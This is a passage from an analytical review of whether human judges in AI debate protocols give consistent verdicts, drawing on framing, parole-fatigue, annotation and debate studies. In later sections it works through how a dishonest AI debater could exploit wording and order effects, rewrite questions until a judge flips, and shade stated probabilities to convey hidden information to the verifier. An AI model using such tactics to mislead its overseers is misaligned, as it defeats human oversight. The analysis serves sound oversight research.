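Researchers usually assign the wording at random in an experiment, so participants can learn nothing from it. Participants may not know this, and could be drawing conclusions from the wording out of a habit that works well in conversation. *Framing Effects*, an encyclopedia entry by Sher and McKenzie, leaves open whether their account also applies to risky choices such as the disease problem.

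Debate also differs from ordinary conversation because the speakers are trying to win. When speakers and listeners competed in an experiment by Leong (2018), speakers stopped choosing words in the usual informative way, and listeners stopped drawing different conclusions from different wordings. If debate judges are equally wary, information leakage may matter less to them than to participants in most framing studies.

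### Two wordings are two questions

The dispute over equivalence is mostly about whether people are irrational. Debate theory doesn't depend on the answer, because a reworded question is a new input to the oracle. If people answer the two wordings differently, reasonably or not, this contradicts only the separate assumption that a claim has one answer however it is worded.

Suppose an AI system must keep only studies that meet a standard, defined as having no clear methodological flaw. The system could ask raters whether a study has a clear flaw, or whether it meets the standard. By definition, a yes to one question is a no to the other. For one borderline study, 45 out of 100 raters see a clear flaw, 35 consider the study sound and 20 are unsure. The unsure raters answer no to both questions, because they won't call a flaw clear or vouch for the study.

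| Question | Yes | No | Majority verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Does the study contain a clear flaw?" | 45 | 55 | Keep it |
| "Does the study meet the standard?" | 35 | 65 | Leave it out |

Asking thousands more raters would only confirm both majorities. If z₁ and z₂ are the two questions, a judge who treated them as opposites would satisfy

P(O(z₁) = 1) + P(O(z₂) = 1) = 1

but here the sum is 0.45 + 0.35 = 0.80. No rule in the definition of a stochastic oracle connects a question to its opposite, so the same oracle can give both sets of answers.

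In the 2023 protocols, the wording is chosen before the debate begins, when somebody specifies the task. One version of the review uses the question about flaws and keeps the study if the answer is no, and the other uses the question about the standard and keeps the study if the answer is yes. With a stochastic oracle, the first version keeps the study with probability 55% and the second with probability 35%. The theorems apply to both versions, and an honest debater can defend the correct output of either, but the theorems don't determine which version the user wanted.

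The 20-point shift and the average 26-point gap in risky-choice experiments are both larger than the 16.7 points that a claim with a 2/3 chance of yes can absorb when K = 1. Judgments about a study's methods may well be less sensitive to wording than choices about an imaginary disease, but these experiments didn't test such judgments.

The wording can also change between training and a dispute. Suppose Alice learned to predict answers to the question about flaws, and she correctly gives a probability of 45%. Bob disputes it, and the people running the debate instead ask the raters whether the study meets the standard, counting each "no" as a vote that it is flawed. 65% of the raters say no. That is 20 points from Alice's figure, or 120 times the gap that the stochastic protocol allows when K = 1, so Alice loses even though she was honest. The proof doesn't cover this case, because the raters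 answered a different question from the one in the computation.

In protocols where Alice splits a claim into sub-claims, she chooses the wording at every split, so a dishonest Alice could pick whichever version suits her. Stability gives some protection if the wording affects the answers to few enough sub-claims.

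## Do judgments drift with fatigue, practice or stress?

Even if the wording and order of the questions never change, a judge may answer differently as she gets tired over a day, learns over a project, or becomes distressed. The best-known evidence about tiredness comes from Israeli parole boards.

### Parole rulings between meals

In *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (2011), Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso analysed 1,112 rulings that eight judges made over 50 days. The judges had 22.5 years of experience on average, and their two boards handled about 40% of Israel's parole requests. Each judge heard 14 to 35 cases a day, at about six minutes each, and took two meal breaks, which split the day into three sessions.

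Judges granted about 65% of requests at the start of a session and almost none at the end. The share returned to about 65% after a break. All eight judges were more generous at the start than at the end. The pattern remained after controls for the severity of the crime, time served, previous imprisonment and whether the prisoner had a rehabilitation programme to go to.

Danziger and colleagues suggested that repeated decisions tire judges, who then fall back on the easier answer of leaving the prisoner where he is. Granting a request did take more work. Favourable rulings took 7.4 minutes on average, compared with 5.2 for unfavourable ones, and their written verdicts were almost twice as long. The number of cases already heard also predicted rulings better than the minutes elapsed, though the two rise together and are hard to separate. Nearly half of the rejections were postponements that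 set a date for another review.

A debate judge may also find one answer easier to give than the other. If agreeing with Alice means following a technical step and disagreeing only means saying "I'm not convinced", a tired judge would favour Bob whatever the merits. This shift would be systematic, and the debaters could cause it by making their arguments more tiring to read.

### Who went last, and when the judge stopped

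The explanation assumes that the cases at the end of a session were like those at the start. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard disputed this after interviewing people involved in the hearings, including a judge. They reported that prisoners without a lawyer usually went last in each session. In their own data, about a third of prisoners had no lawyer, and these prisoners succeeded 15% of the time, compared with 35% for the rest.

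In their *Reply to Weinshall-Margel and Shapard* (2011), Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso added legal representation to the analysis and found that case order and meal breaks still predicted the rulings. The critics' figures also suggest that representation can't explain the whole decline. If every prisoner with a lawyer went first, the success rate would fall from 35% to 15% within a session, much less than the observed fall from 65% to nearly zero. But Glöckner (2016) points out in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited* that the reply did not settle how much of the effect remained.

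Glöckner's own explanation comes from simulating a judge who makes no errors and hears her cases in random order. She should grant 36% of them. Each session lasts about an hour, and if she can tell that the next case would run past the end, she takes her break and starts the next session with that case.

This judge's standards never change, but because favourable rulings take longer, she appears to get harsher towards the end of a session and then recover, much like the real record. With fifteen minutes left, she would start almost any case. With five minutes left, she has time for only 12% of the cases she would grant but 46% of those she would reject, so about 13% of the cases she can still start end in a yes. The cases she puts off are more often ones she will grant, so about 45% of rulings at the start of the next session are favourable.

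Session length creates a simpler form of the same problem. Sessions ranged from 2 to 28 cases, and a session could include many cases only if most of them were quick. Quick cases were mostly rejections, so the late positions come from a few sessions with few approvals.

Glöckner's account doesn't explain everything either. His simulated rate starts at about 45%, while the real one started at 65%, even first thing in the morning when there were few postponed cases to hear. His simulated judge also has to guess how long a case will take, but Danziger and colleagues had reported that judges knew nothing about upcoming cases. When he removed this foresight, the rate fell by only about 15 points, and it fell at all only because he dropped the last 5% of cases from each session, as the original analysis had, and let successive rulings resemble each other slightly. He concludes that fatigue may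 have had some effect, but a much smaller one than the original graph suggests. Nobody outside the original team has been able to check this, because the data's suppliers did not allow the researchers to share it.

*Early Release and Recidivism* (Meier, Levav and Meier, 2020) gives the original finding some support. It also used Israeli court data and found that judges denied parole more often the further a case was from their last break, though the pattern was weaker than in the 2011 study. Levav worked on both studies, so this isn't an independent replication.

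Anyone looking for fatigue in debate judges could make the same mistake. If verdicts for Alice take longer than verdicts for Bob and the judges decide when to stop, Bob will seem to do better late in a session even if no judge tires.

### How large could the effect of fatigue be?

Glöckner calculates that a fall from 65% to 5% is an effect of d = 1.96. That is more than three times the framing effect in the Many Labs replication of the disease problem. He considers an effect this large implausible because laboratory evidence for the proposed cause is so weak.

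Ego depletion, the idea that decisions and self-control draw on a limited mental resource, could explain why judgments drift with fatigue. One meta-analysis that corrected for unpublished results put its effect between −0.10 and 0.25 standard deviations. Later, 23 laboratories ran the same experiment on 2,142 people and found an effect of 0.04, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

The same conversion shows what these estimates would mean for a judge who starts a session by granting 65% of requests.

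| Source of the estimate | Effect size (d) | Share granted at the end of the session |
|---|---|---|
| Parole boards, as observed | 1.96 | 5% |
| Top of the meta-analysis range | 0.25 | 54% |
| The 23 laboratories | 0.04 | 63% |

A working day may well be more tiring than a laboratory task, so real effects could be larger than those in the last two rows. But even the small estimates matter for some debate protocols. With K = 1, a claim with a 2/3 chance of yes could survive an 11-point fall if the debaters predicted it. If they didn't, the 1.7-point fall in the last row would be about ten times the gap that the stochastic protocol allows.

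### Relabelling the same texts after a project

Fatigue within a day and practice over weeks can shift judgments in different directions. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues, 2026), 25 annotators (psychologists, communication experts, teachers, parents and adolescents) labeled AI-written dialogues in which someone tries to influence a teenager. For each dialogue, they picked from 20 influence techniques, such as flattery, and described the influencer's intentions and the likely consequences.

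Each annotator labelled 30 dialogues in the first week, about 175 new ones over the next two weeks, and then the original 30 again from scratch.

| Measure | First round | Same texts, after the project |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes per text | 6.56 | 5.86 |
| Agreement between annotators (Krippendorff's alpha) | 0.319 | 0.327 |
| Techniques per text, experts | 2.06 | 2.29 |
| Techniques per text, non-experts | 2.68 | 2.51 |
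| Annotators' certainty, out of 5 | 3.67 | 3.92 |
| Self-reported workload | 50.8 | 60.6 |

The annotators worked about 11% faster in the second round. Familiarity with the texts can't fully explain this, because the annotators also sped up steadily on the new dialogues between the two rounds. The small rise in agreement between annotators could be due to chance.

The annotators kept only about 65% of their original labels, though the total number of technique labels barely changed, from 1,821 to 1,816. Their agreement with themselves, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.442 overall, 0.514 for experts and 0.394 for non-experts. They used "Labeling" 46% more often and "Liking" 25% less often, and the most common substitution was from "Liking" to "Labeling". Markiewicz and colleagues think that annotators were replacing vague impressions with more specific categories. Techniques visible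 in behaviour, such as making an unreasonable request first so that the next one looks modest, were among the most stable.

The average number of techniques found per text also hid opposite changes. It barely moved (2.43 and 2.42) because experts found more the second time and non-experts found fewer. A debate that drew its raters from only one of these groups would face a drift that the pooled average doesn't show.

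It is harder to say whether the annotators got better, because the dialogues had no agreed correct labels. Markiewicz and colleagues looked for indirect signs instead. Annotators felt more competent, and experts listed about one more consequence per dialogue (3.27, up from 2.28). Language models that learned from the second set of labels also predicted labels on the other dialogues slightly better. With 30 examples, one model's score rose from 0.521 to 0.536, where 1 is a perfect match.

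This last test has a weakness. After the first round, the same annotators produced the labels that the models had to predict. If their habits settled early in the project, their second set of labels would match those habits better than their first set, whether or not the habits were good.

Practice is the most likely cause of the changes, but the organisers also held a session after the first round to answer questions, which may have changed how annotators understood the task. Annotators reported a heavier workload the second time, with more effort and frustration, and rated their own performance lower. Markiewicz and colleagues read this as a sign of learning, since people who know more notice more of their mistakes, but the annotators may also have been tired after labelling more than 200 texts. Because everyone relabelled the texts at the end, the study can't separate learning from fatigue.

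In debate, Alice's predictions can become outdated even when judges improve. If raters found "Labeling" in 10% of dialogues at first and then used the label 46% more often, they would find it in 14.6%, and Alice's older prediction would be off by almost 30 times the allowed gap. Retraining Alice on newer answers helps, but recruiting more raters doesn't if they have all had the same practice.

### Preferences averaged over states

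Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (dated September 2026), suggest that stress could cause a similar drift. They argue that people who rate AI answers may prefer different answers when distressed, for example after hours of reading about violence or abuse. They use "rater state" to mean a rater's current mood, attention and composure, as opposed to lasting traits such as beliefs.

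Their model starts from a common assumption in RLHF. Each answer y to a prompt x has a score r, and the chance that a rater prefers y to another answer y′ depends on the difference between their scores. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk let the scores depend on the rater's state s:

p_s(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(x, y | s) − r(x, y′ | s))

Here σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)), which turns any difference into a probability. The dataset doesn't record the raters' states, so an AI system trained on it learns the average of p_s over the states they were in.

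In the simplest case there are two states. If a fraction f of the labels come from strained raters, and strain changes the probability of preferring y by δ, the average is

p̄ = p₀ + fδ

where p₀ is the probability for unstrained raters. If 20% of labels come from strained raters and strain adds 15 points, the average moves by 3 points, from 50% to 53% for example.

Collecting more labels under the same conditions doesn't remove the 3-point shift. Raters who work together may also be strained at the same time, which would make their labels correlated. With groups of 200 labels and a modest correlation of 0.1 within each group, 1,000 labels carry only about as much information as 48 independent ones. This makes the shift harder to measure but doesn't change its size.

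Training can then amplify it. In the model, moving a preference from 50% to 53% raises the difference in scores by 0.12. Training then multiplies the AI system's odds of giving the favoured answer by e^(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty that keeps the system close to its starting point. If λ is 0.1, the odds more than triple. Debate also trains AI systems on judges' verdicts, so it could amplify a drift in the judges in a similar way.

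Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer all of this as a hypothesis with a plan for testing it. They present no data on raters, and the numbers in their examples are illustrative. They cite documented strain among content moderators, who do related work, but acknowledge that little direct evidence exists about people who compare AI answers. They predict that strained raters will favour answers that validate the user's feelings immediately and leave practical advice for later.

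The proposed audit would give AI systems 200 prompts, some about grief or loneliness and others neutral, and measure how much validation comes before any advice in the answers. A first trial would compare three versions of one openly available model from successive stages of training. The trial could show whether the measurements work, but not whether raters' stress caused any difference. Showing that would require records of individual raters over time, which companies keep private, or an experiment that varied the raters' conditions.

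The hypothesis would lose support if labels stayed stable over a session and over months, after accounting for changes in topic, instructions and the model being rated. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also warn that checking the trained system against more labels from the same strained raters would not reveal the problem, because the system and the new labels would contain the same shift.

Averaging over raters' states doesn't necessarily conflict with debate theory. If a fifth of the pool is always strained and each answer comes from a newly drawn rater, the pool is still a stochastic oracle. The theory fails when the mixture changes, for example if the people running the debate send a dispute to a panel that has just finished a distressing shift.

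### Lapses that cancel and lapses that don't

Fatigue can reduce one panel's accuracy much more than another's, even when both are equally tired. Suppose 60% of attentive raters would call a study flawed, and we treat the majority's answer as correct. Late in a long session, raters on both panels stop reading properly on 30% of items. Raters on one panel answer those items at random, while raters on the other choose "not flawed" because answering "flawed" would require them to name the flaw.

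The panel that guesses answers "flawed" 57% of the time (0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 50%), while the panel with a default does so only 42% of the time (0.7 × 60%). In the notation above, f is 0.3 for both panels, but δ is −10 points for the first and −60 points for the second.

| Number of independent answers | Chance of a wrong majority, all attentive | 30% guess at random | 30% press "not flawed" |
|---|---|---|---|
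| 1 | 40% | 43% | 58% |
| 101 | 2% | 8% | 95% |
| 1,001 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | over 99.9% |

Collecting more answers makes up for random guessing, but not for people falling back on the same default answer. Danziger and colleagues' explanation of the parole rulings describes the default case, shown in the second panel. If that explanation is even partly right, the direction of the lapses matters more than how often they happen.

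Random guessing is harmless only under a majority vote, though. It moved the share of "flawed" answers from 60% to 57%, which is 18 times the gap that the stochastic protocol allows when K = 1. An honest Alice would be safe only if the raters she learned from had lapsed about as often.

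## How have human judges behaved in AI debate experiments?

The studies of order, wording and fatigue had people judge parole requests, short texts and survey questions. Since 2019, several research groups have had people judge debates instead. They mainly wanted to know whether debate helps people find the right answer, so they measured accuracy. What their results imply about consistency depends on how they designed the experiments.

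### The call for social scientists

Irving and Askell (2019) argued in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* that only experiments could show whether people are good enough judges, and that social scientists should run them. They proposed using human debaters until AI systems could argue well in ordinary language. They expected debate to help strong judges reach answers they couldn't have reached alone, but to worsen the biases of weak judges.

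They listed seven questions for researchers:

- how well untrained people judge
- how to identify good judges
- whether skill carries over between subjects
- whether training helps
- which kinds of question people answer best
- which rules make a debate easier to judge
- how judges should work together

None of these examines whether a judge would give the same verdict again. To identify good judges, Irving and Askell suggested comparing a person's verdicts with those of other judges, experts, or people with more time to think. They didn't suggest comparing them with the person's own earlier verdicts. They expected noise and wrote that more samples reduce it, but that is true only of errors that judges don't share.

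They also described two informal debates about theoretical computer science, each between an expert telling the truth and an expert lying. In the first, the lay judge misunderstood the question and picked the liar, and the honest debater never found out about the misunderstanding. In the second, the judge could ask questions throughout. The researchers then showed the transcript to several other people, in case the original judge had picked up clues from the debaters' faces. The original judge and everyone who read the transcript identified the honest debater.

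Testing a judge's consistency also requires a written transcript, which the same person can read again months later. A judge can't repeat a live debate she took part in, because her questions shape what the debaters write.

### Careful judges who still picked the liar

*Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020) reports on debate experiments that a team at OpenAI ran in the second half of 2019. The team first planned to have many workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, judge each transcript. They dropped the plan partly because the workers rushed. But debates still didn't work reliably when smart, motivated judges spent about an hour on each one and could question the debaters.

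The team then changed the rules, aiming for more than 90% correct verdicts with at most ten minutes of reading. They had both debaters write at the same time because they worried that going first or last might be an advantage.

Ambiguous wording was one of the main problems. In a debate about a floating iceberg with an air bubble inside, the liar claimed that the iceberg's "displacement" increases when the air escapes. This is true of the ice alone but false of the ice and air together, and the liar switched between the two meanings as needed. Barnes and colleagues responded by adding cross-examination, so that the honest debater could show the judge any contradiction.

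Ambiguous wording can also make a person's judgments inconsistent. Someone who reads "the iceberg" as ice alone in March and as ice plus air in June could reverse her verdict without changing her mind about the physics.

### Judges who could not read the story

The two best-known experiments used questions about science-fiction stories that the debaters could read but the judges could not. Each question had a right answer and a plausible wrong one. The debaters could show the judges short quotes that software had checked against the story.

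In the first experiment, *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), 19 people served as both debaters and judges. Twelve were undergraduates on New York University's debate team. The judges gave the right answer 84% of the time after debates between people and 74% of the time after consultancy, in which a single expert argues for one answer, and that answer is wrong half the time. When GPT-4 did the arguing, debate and consultancy gave similar results.

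After each round, the judge stated a probability for each answer and either ended the debate or paid a small penalty to continue. Her score was

log₂(probability she gave the right answer) − 0.05 × (number of times she continued)

A judge who ended 90% confident in an answer lost 0.15 points if it was right and 3.3 if it was wrong, so she had no incentive to exaggerate her confidence. The judges' probabilities were fairly accurate overall, but too high when they were very sure. A third of their mistakes came when they stopped after one round or immediately after changing their minds. A judge's verdict therefore depended partly on her patience, which could vary from day to day.

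Michael and colleagues assigned the answers to the debaters at random. The debaters wrote their opening statements without seeing each other's, and after that debater A always wrote before debater B. Random assignment stops an order effect from favouring true or false answers on average, but the order can still change verdicts. If judges were right 90% of the time when the honest debater wrote last and 78% when the honest debater wrote first, average accuracy would be 84%, which wouldn't show the difference.

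The judges also learned the right answer after every debate so that they could improve. The experiment ran from February to August 2023, but consultancy sessions started only after the researchers developed them in June. If practice made people better judges, it would have helped consultancy more, and the 10-point gap would understate the benefit of debate.

In the second experiment, reported in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), AI systems argued, with both debaters writing simultaneously for three rounds. Human judges were right 88% of the time after debate, 78% after consultancy, and 60% when they saw only the question and the two answers. Their stated confidence also matched their accuracy better after debate than after consultancy. In earlier research, people who could read the stories scored 89% on the same kind of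 question, so judges did almost as well after debate.

Khan and colleagues hired 30 people as judges and kept 21, based on how well they agreed with one another and how well they explained their answers. This filter removes people who answer at random, but it also removes a perfectly consistent judge with unusual standards. The 88% result therefore applies to people who tend to agree with other judges, and a less selected pool might do worse.

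Neither experiment could measure test-retest agreement. Michael and colleagues let each person judge only one question per story, and in the human experiments of Khan and colleagues a story could appear only once. These limits were sensible, because a judge who had already seen quotes from a story would have an unfair advantage. For AI judges, Khan and colleagues ran every transcript twice, swapping the debaters' order the second time. Doing the same with people would require a gap between readings long enough for them to forget the first.

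### Judges who already had an opinion

In the story experiments, judges started with almost no opinion. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues instead recruited people with mainstream or sceptical views on COVID-19 to judge factual claims about it. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after consultancy. Debate also caused fewer harmful changes of mind than consultancy, which tended to make people more confident whether or not they were right.

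*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used less familiar subjects, such as supersonic aircraft and nuclear fusion. Participants first chose between a true and a false general statement, for example that people have or have not built reliable supersonic aircraft. They then chose between two more specific statements and rated their confidence. After reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, they chose between the specific statements again.

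Carro and colleagues had the debaters write simultaneously, because earlier work had found that judges can favour whoever speaks second. They also made two versions of each of the 100 debates, with the order of the arguments swapped. Each participant read only one debate, so no earlier case could influence the verdict. The researchers excluded people who finished very quickly or failed an attention check, leaving 507 of about 690. These exclusions probably also removed some of the least consistent judges.

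Each person gave only one verdict, so it is impossible to tell whether errors came from careless judges or hard debates. But accuracy depended heavily on what people believed beforehand. Among the 92 judges in the main debate condition, 70.2% of those who started with the true general belief picked the right specific statement after the debate, compared with 44.4% of those who started with the false one.

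The researchers deliberately kept the two groups about equal in size. If the share of judges with the true belief fell by 10 points, the share choosing the right statement would fall by about 2.6 points, even if no individual judge changed. That is roughly 15 times the gap the stochastic protocol allows when K = 1.

Voting widened the gap between the groups. Carro and colleagues grouped 216 judges into 72 panels of three who had read the same debate. When most of a panel started with the true general belief, the majority verdict was right 83.3% of the time. When most started with the false belief, it was right only 41.7% of the time.

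### How many changes of mind were noise?

Three groups in this experiment answered a question, read a debate and answered again. Two of the groups then discussed the question, one with other people and the other with two AI systems. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Group | Judges | Right before | Right after | Changed from right to wrong | Changed from wrong to right |
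|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate only | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 4 | 19 |
| Debate, before discussion with people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% | 7 | 21 |
| Debate, before discussion with AI systems | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% | 14 | 18 |
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 18 | 16 |

The paper's main result is the 16-point gain in the first row, but that group started lowest. The other two groups gained 11 and 4 points, and neither gain was statistically reliable. Together, the three debate groups went from 48.5% to 58.6%, a gain of about 10 points.

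Changing an answer after a debate isn't necessarily inconsistent, because debates are meant to change people's minds. But some judges would have changed their answers anyway. In the three debate groups, 25 of the 157 judges who started out right (16%) ended up wrong. If the judges who started out wrong had switched arbitrarily at the same rate, about 27 of those 167 would have ended up right. In fact 58 did, so the debate seems to account for roughly half of the corrections.

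This estimate is rough because an honest argument gives people who are already right a reason to keep their answers, and they might have changed them more often without it. A control group that answered twice after reading something unrelated would have measured the noise directly.

The discussions come closest to a retest, because people answered the question about the debate again afterwards. Of 232 answers, 204 (88%) stayed the same, 13 changed to the wrong answer, and 15 changed to the right one. Only a few minutes had passed, so people surely remembered their previous answers. Some may also have changed their answers because of the discussion, so the 88% could overstate or understate their consistency.

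People were less consistent across related questions. Before reading anything, only 67% of participants chose the specific statement that fitted their general belief, when guessing would give 50%. For example, some people presumably said both that nobody had built reliable supersonic aircraft and that an American ban had hurt the existing market for supersonic flights. A debate that splits a claim into sub-claims could have the same problem, because a judge's answers to the parts may not fit her answer to the whole.

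### What accuracy implies about consistency

None of the studies described here reports test-retest agreement on debate transcripts. If we assume that the judge is a stochastic oracle, the studies' accuracy figures still set some limits on that agreement.

Suppose a judge's average accuracy is 88%. If she has the same 88% chance of being right on every question, two of her answers to the same question match 79% of the time (0.88² + 0.12²). If she is always right on 88% of the questions and always wrong on the rest, her answers always match. Any other spread of accuracy across questions gives a match rate between 79% and 100%.

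| Experiment | Accuracy after debate | Lowest possible self-agreement | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | 88% | 79% | 100% |
| Michael and colleagues | 84% | 73% | 100% |
| Rahman and colleagues | 70.1% | 58% | 100% |
| Carro and colleagues, debate only | 57.6% | 51% | 100% |

Taking a majority vote over repeated answers would help a judge at the low end of this range but not one at the high end, and the published averages don't show which kind of judge took part.

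Other properties would be easier to estimate from existing data. Carro and colleagues made two versions of each debate, so comparing accuracy when the true statement came first and when it came second would give the average effect of position. Michael and colleagues' judges each judged many debates over several months, so their records could show whether accuracy drifted or whether one verdict influenced the next. However, there would be few verdicts per person, and the feedback after each debate would make drift hard to separate from learning. Estimating the effect of wording would require two versions of the same debate that differ only in wording.

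### What the Alignment Project asks for

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has published research priorities for several fields as part of its Alignment Project. The document for psychologists, *Cognitive Science*, is mostly about systematic error in human judgments of AI systems' work. Its questions include whether it helps to give confident judges more weight, pool several people's judgments, let people discuss a case first, or give them more time to think.

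Carro and colleagues offer early evidence from 72 panels of judges. Weighting votes by confidence gave the right verdict in 47 panels, compared with 45 for a simple majority, a difference too small to show that weighting helps. Discussion didn't improve accuracy. Judges' confidence was informative but too high. Among those who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100, 75% were right.

AISI also wants researchers to try debate protocols on people, including cross-examination and the prover-estimator protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues. Cross-examination is hard to test because nobody can copy a human debater as they were earlier in the debate. Barnes and colleagues suggested pairing each debater with a partner who leaves the room and later answers the question based only on the earlier part of the debate. Nobody had tested the prover-estimator protocol when AISI wrote its agenda.

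AISI's request closest to the fixed-oracle assumption is for experiments on how small changes to the inputs affect debate and similar protocols when people take part. It says it knows of no earlier work on this. Such changes could include a reworded question or a different order of arguments. The agenda doesn't specifically cover whether people give the same verdict when nothing changes.

An experiment on small changes would need a baseline for how often judges change their verdicts when the transcript stays the same. Suppose researchers swap two arguments in a transcript, show it to the same judges a month later, and find that 30% of the verdicts change. If 25% would have changed anyway, as happened when annotators relabelled contested texts after two weeks, the swap accounts for only about 5 percentage points. Estimating the baseline to within 5 points would take about 290 repeated verdicts,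 assuming they are independent. Carro and colleagues had more people than that, 324, read a debate and then answer the same question again, but judges in a baseline study would have to return after they had forgotten their first answers.

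## Which inconsistencies could decide a debate wrongly, and which cancel out?

A judge who reverses one verdict in four may do a debate little harm, while a judge who reverses one in twenty may hand it to the liar. Besides the rate, the outcome depends on:

- whether the deviation differs from one asking to the next
- whether other judges deviate in the same way
- whether chance, the protocol's designer or a debater sets the presentation

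| Deviation | Differs between askings? | Shared between judges? | Who sets the presentation? | Effect on a debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent occasion noise | Yes | No | Chance | Cancels out in a majority vote |
| One judge's lasting strictness | No | No | Chance | Cancels out across a large panel, but not across one judge's answers |
| Order effect, with the order randomised | Yes | Yes | Chance | Cancels out across askings |
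| Constant shift caused by the official wording | No | Yes | Designer | Never cancels; the proofs hold, but perhaps for the wrong answer |
| Drift from fatigue, practice or the previous case | Between sessions, hardly within one | Yes, within a panel | Chance or designer | More answers from the same session don't help; can break the proofs if the debaters haven't noticed |
| Wording or order effect that a debater exploits | Only if the debater changes tactics | Yes | Debater | Pushes every answer towards the same side |

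Annotators changed 25.8% of their answers after two weeks, and those changes may include both noise that cancels out and shifts that don't. Experiments on wording and order usually compare the averages of large groups, which noise barely affects. An effect shows up in those averages only when many people deviate in the same direction, as they did in the 28-point framing gap and the 3-to-13-point shifts in the Gallup polls.

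The experimenters assigned the wording or order at random. Doing the same in a debate would mostly average out the effect, but if a debater chose the wording or order, the same people would all err in that debater's favour.

### Why more answers stop helping

Even a weak tendency for raters to err together limits what a large panel can achieve. Suppose r raters each answer yes with probability p. One answer has variance p(1 − p). If c is the correlation between any two raters' answers, their covariance is c × p(1 − p). The total number of yes answers then has variance

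r × p(1 − p) + r(r − 1) × c × p(1 − p)

and dividing by r² gives the variance of the share who say yes:

variance = p(1 − p)[1 + (r − 1)c] / r

If c is 0, the variance shrinks towards zero as r grows. Otherwise it never falls below c × p(1 − p), however many people answer. In the caffeine example, where p is 0.75, a correlation of only 0.01 means the standard deviation never falls below √(0.01 × 0.75 × 0.25), or about 0.043.

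| Number of answers | Standard deviation, independent raters | Standard deviation, correlation of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.3 points | 6.1 points |
| 10,000 | 0.43 points | 4.35 points |
| 20 million | 0.01 points | 4.33 points |

The standard deviation of the panels' rates is at least 26 times the gap of 1/600 that the stochastic protocol allows when K = 1. If those rates follow a bell curve, an honest Alice who says 75% wins only about 3% of disputes over her figure, even with 20 million raters.

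A correlation of 0.01 is easy to miss. It would arise, for example, if panels had a rate of about 79% in half the sessions and 71% in the other half. Two raters from the same session would then agree 62.9% of the time, compared with 62.5% if they were independent. Detecting that difference by comparing pairs of raters would take more than 60,000 pairs. Comparing the rates of whole sessions would reveal the correlation much sooner.

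Correlations of this size seem plausible. After approving one case, asylum judges were up to 3.3 percentage points more likely to reject the next. If half the panels in a debate had just said yes to something and the other half had just said no, a 3.3-point gap between them would mean a correlation of about 0.0015. The standard deviation would then never fall below 1.65 points, about ten times the allowed gap. UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory*, a companion to its agenda for psychologists, describes human judges' biases as "highly correlated across time and across different judges", but gives no figure for the correlation.

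The designer can't solve this by widening the allowed gap. With K = 1, the proof's guarantee against false claims drops to even odds once the gap reaches about 2.7 points, and at that width an honest Alice would still lose more than half of her disputes. A wider gap also gives debaters more freedom to shade their stated probabilities. Holland and colleagues show that a debater can do this slightly and still win, and that the hidden information it conveys to the verifier this way can grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

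Majority votes are less sensitive to correlation, because a rate that varies between 71% and 79% always gives a majority for yes. But if the average rate is 55%, a correlation of 0.01 spreads the panels' rates by about 5 points, and even a very large panel reaches the wrong majority about 16% of the time.

Running the debate many times and taking the majority verdict has the same limit. If the honest side wins each of 101 debates with probability 3/5 and the verdicts are independent, the majority is wrong about 2% of the time. A correlation of 0.05 between the verdicts, perhaps because the same few people judge every debate, raises that to about 20%.

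### When a debater chooses the presentation

Suppose a question has 20 presentations that mean the same thing. Each has a 5% chance of flipping the judge's answer, independently of the others. An experimenter who picks presentations at random will report that she is inconsistent 5% of the time. A debater who can predict her answers needs only one presentation that works, and the chance that at least one does is

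1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64

An average inconsistency of 5% therefore lets a skilled liar win on up to 64% of questions.

| Equivalent presentations | Each flips the judge 1% of the time | Each flips the judge 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% |
| 5 | 5% | 23% |
| 20 | 18% | 64% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |

The independence assumption probably exaggerates the danger, because someone with a firm opinion is likely to resist every rewording, while someone without one may be swayed by many of them. If all 20 presentations flip the same judgments, the share of judgments that at least one presentation flips stays at 5%. A more realistic case is between this and independence. Suppose the judge never changes her answer on 80% of questions, and each presentation has a 25% chance of flipping her on the other 20%. Her average inconsistency is still 5%, but at least one presentation flips her on only about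 20% of questions.

But debaters also influence which question reaches the judge. On questions where she wavers, at least one of the 20 presentations works more than 99% of the time.

The calculation also assumes that the debater knows which presentation will work. A debater that can only guess gets the average rate of 5%. But training rewards whatever wins, so a debater that has seen thousands of verdicts may learn which wordings tend to help, even if it can't predict a particular judge's verdict.

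The most important limit on misleading wording is the opponent's right to restate the question. If Alice finds a wording that misleads the judge, Bob can offer another with the same meaning. If a verdict counts only when the judge gives the same answer to both, Alice's trick fails unless every rewording Bob could offer also misleads the judge. Seeing both versions together may also help the judge notice that they mean the same thing, much as the framing effect disappeared when Mandel spelled out both outcomes of a choice.

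A dishonest Bob can also use the right to restate Alice's claim. When her claim is true and fairly worded, he can look for a version that makes the judge contradict herself, and under the same assumptions he finds one 64% of the time. The right to restate therefore reduces wrong verdicts but leaves more debates without a verdict, which is worthwhile when accepting a falsehood is worse than getting no answer. The protocol of Li and colleagues already lets Bob object that Alice's conclusion is too sensitive to errors in her sub-claims, but it doesn't let him object to a sub-claim's wording.

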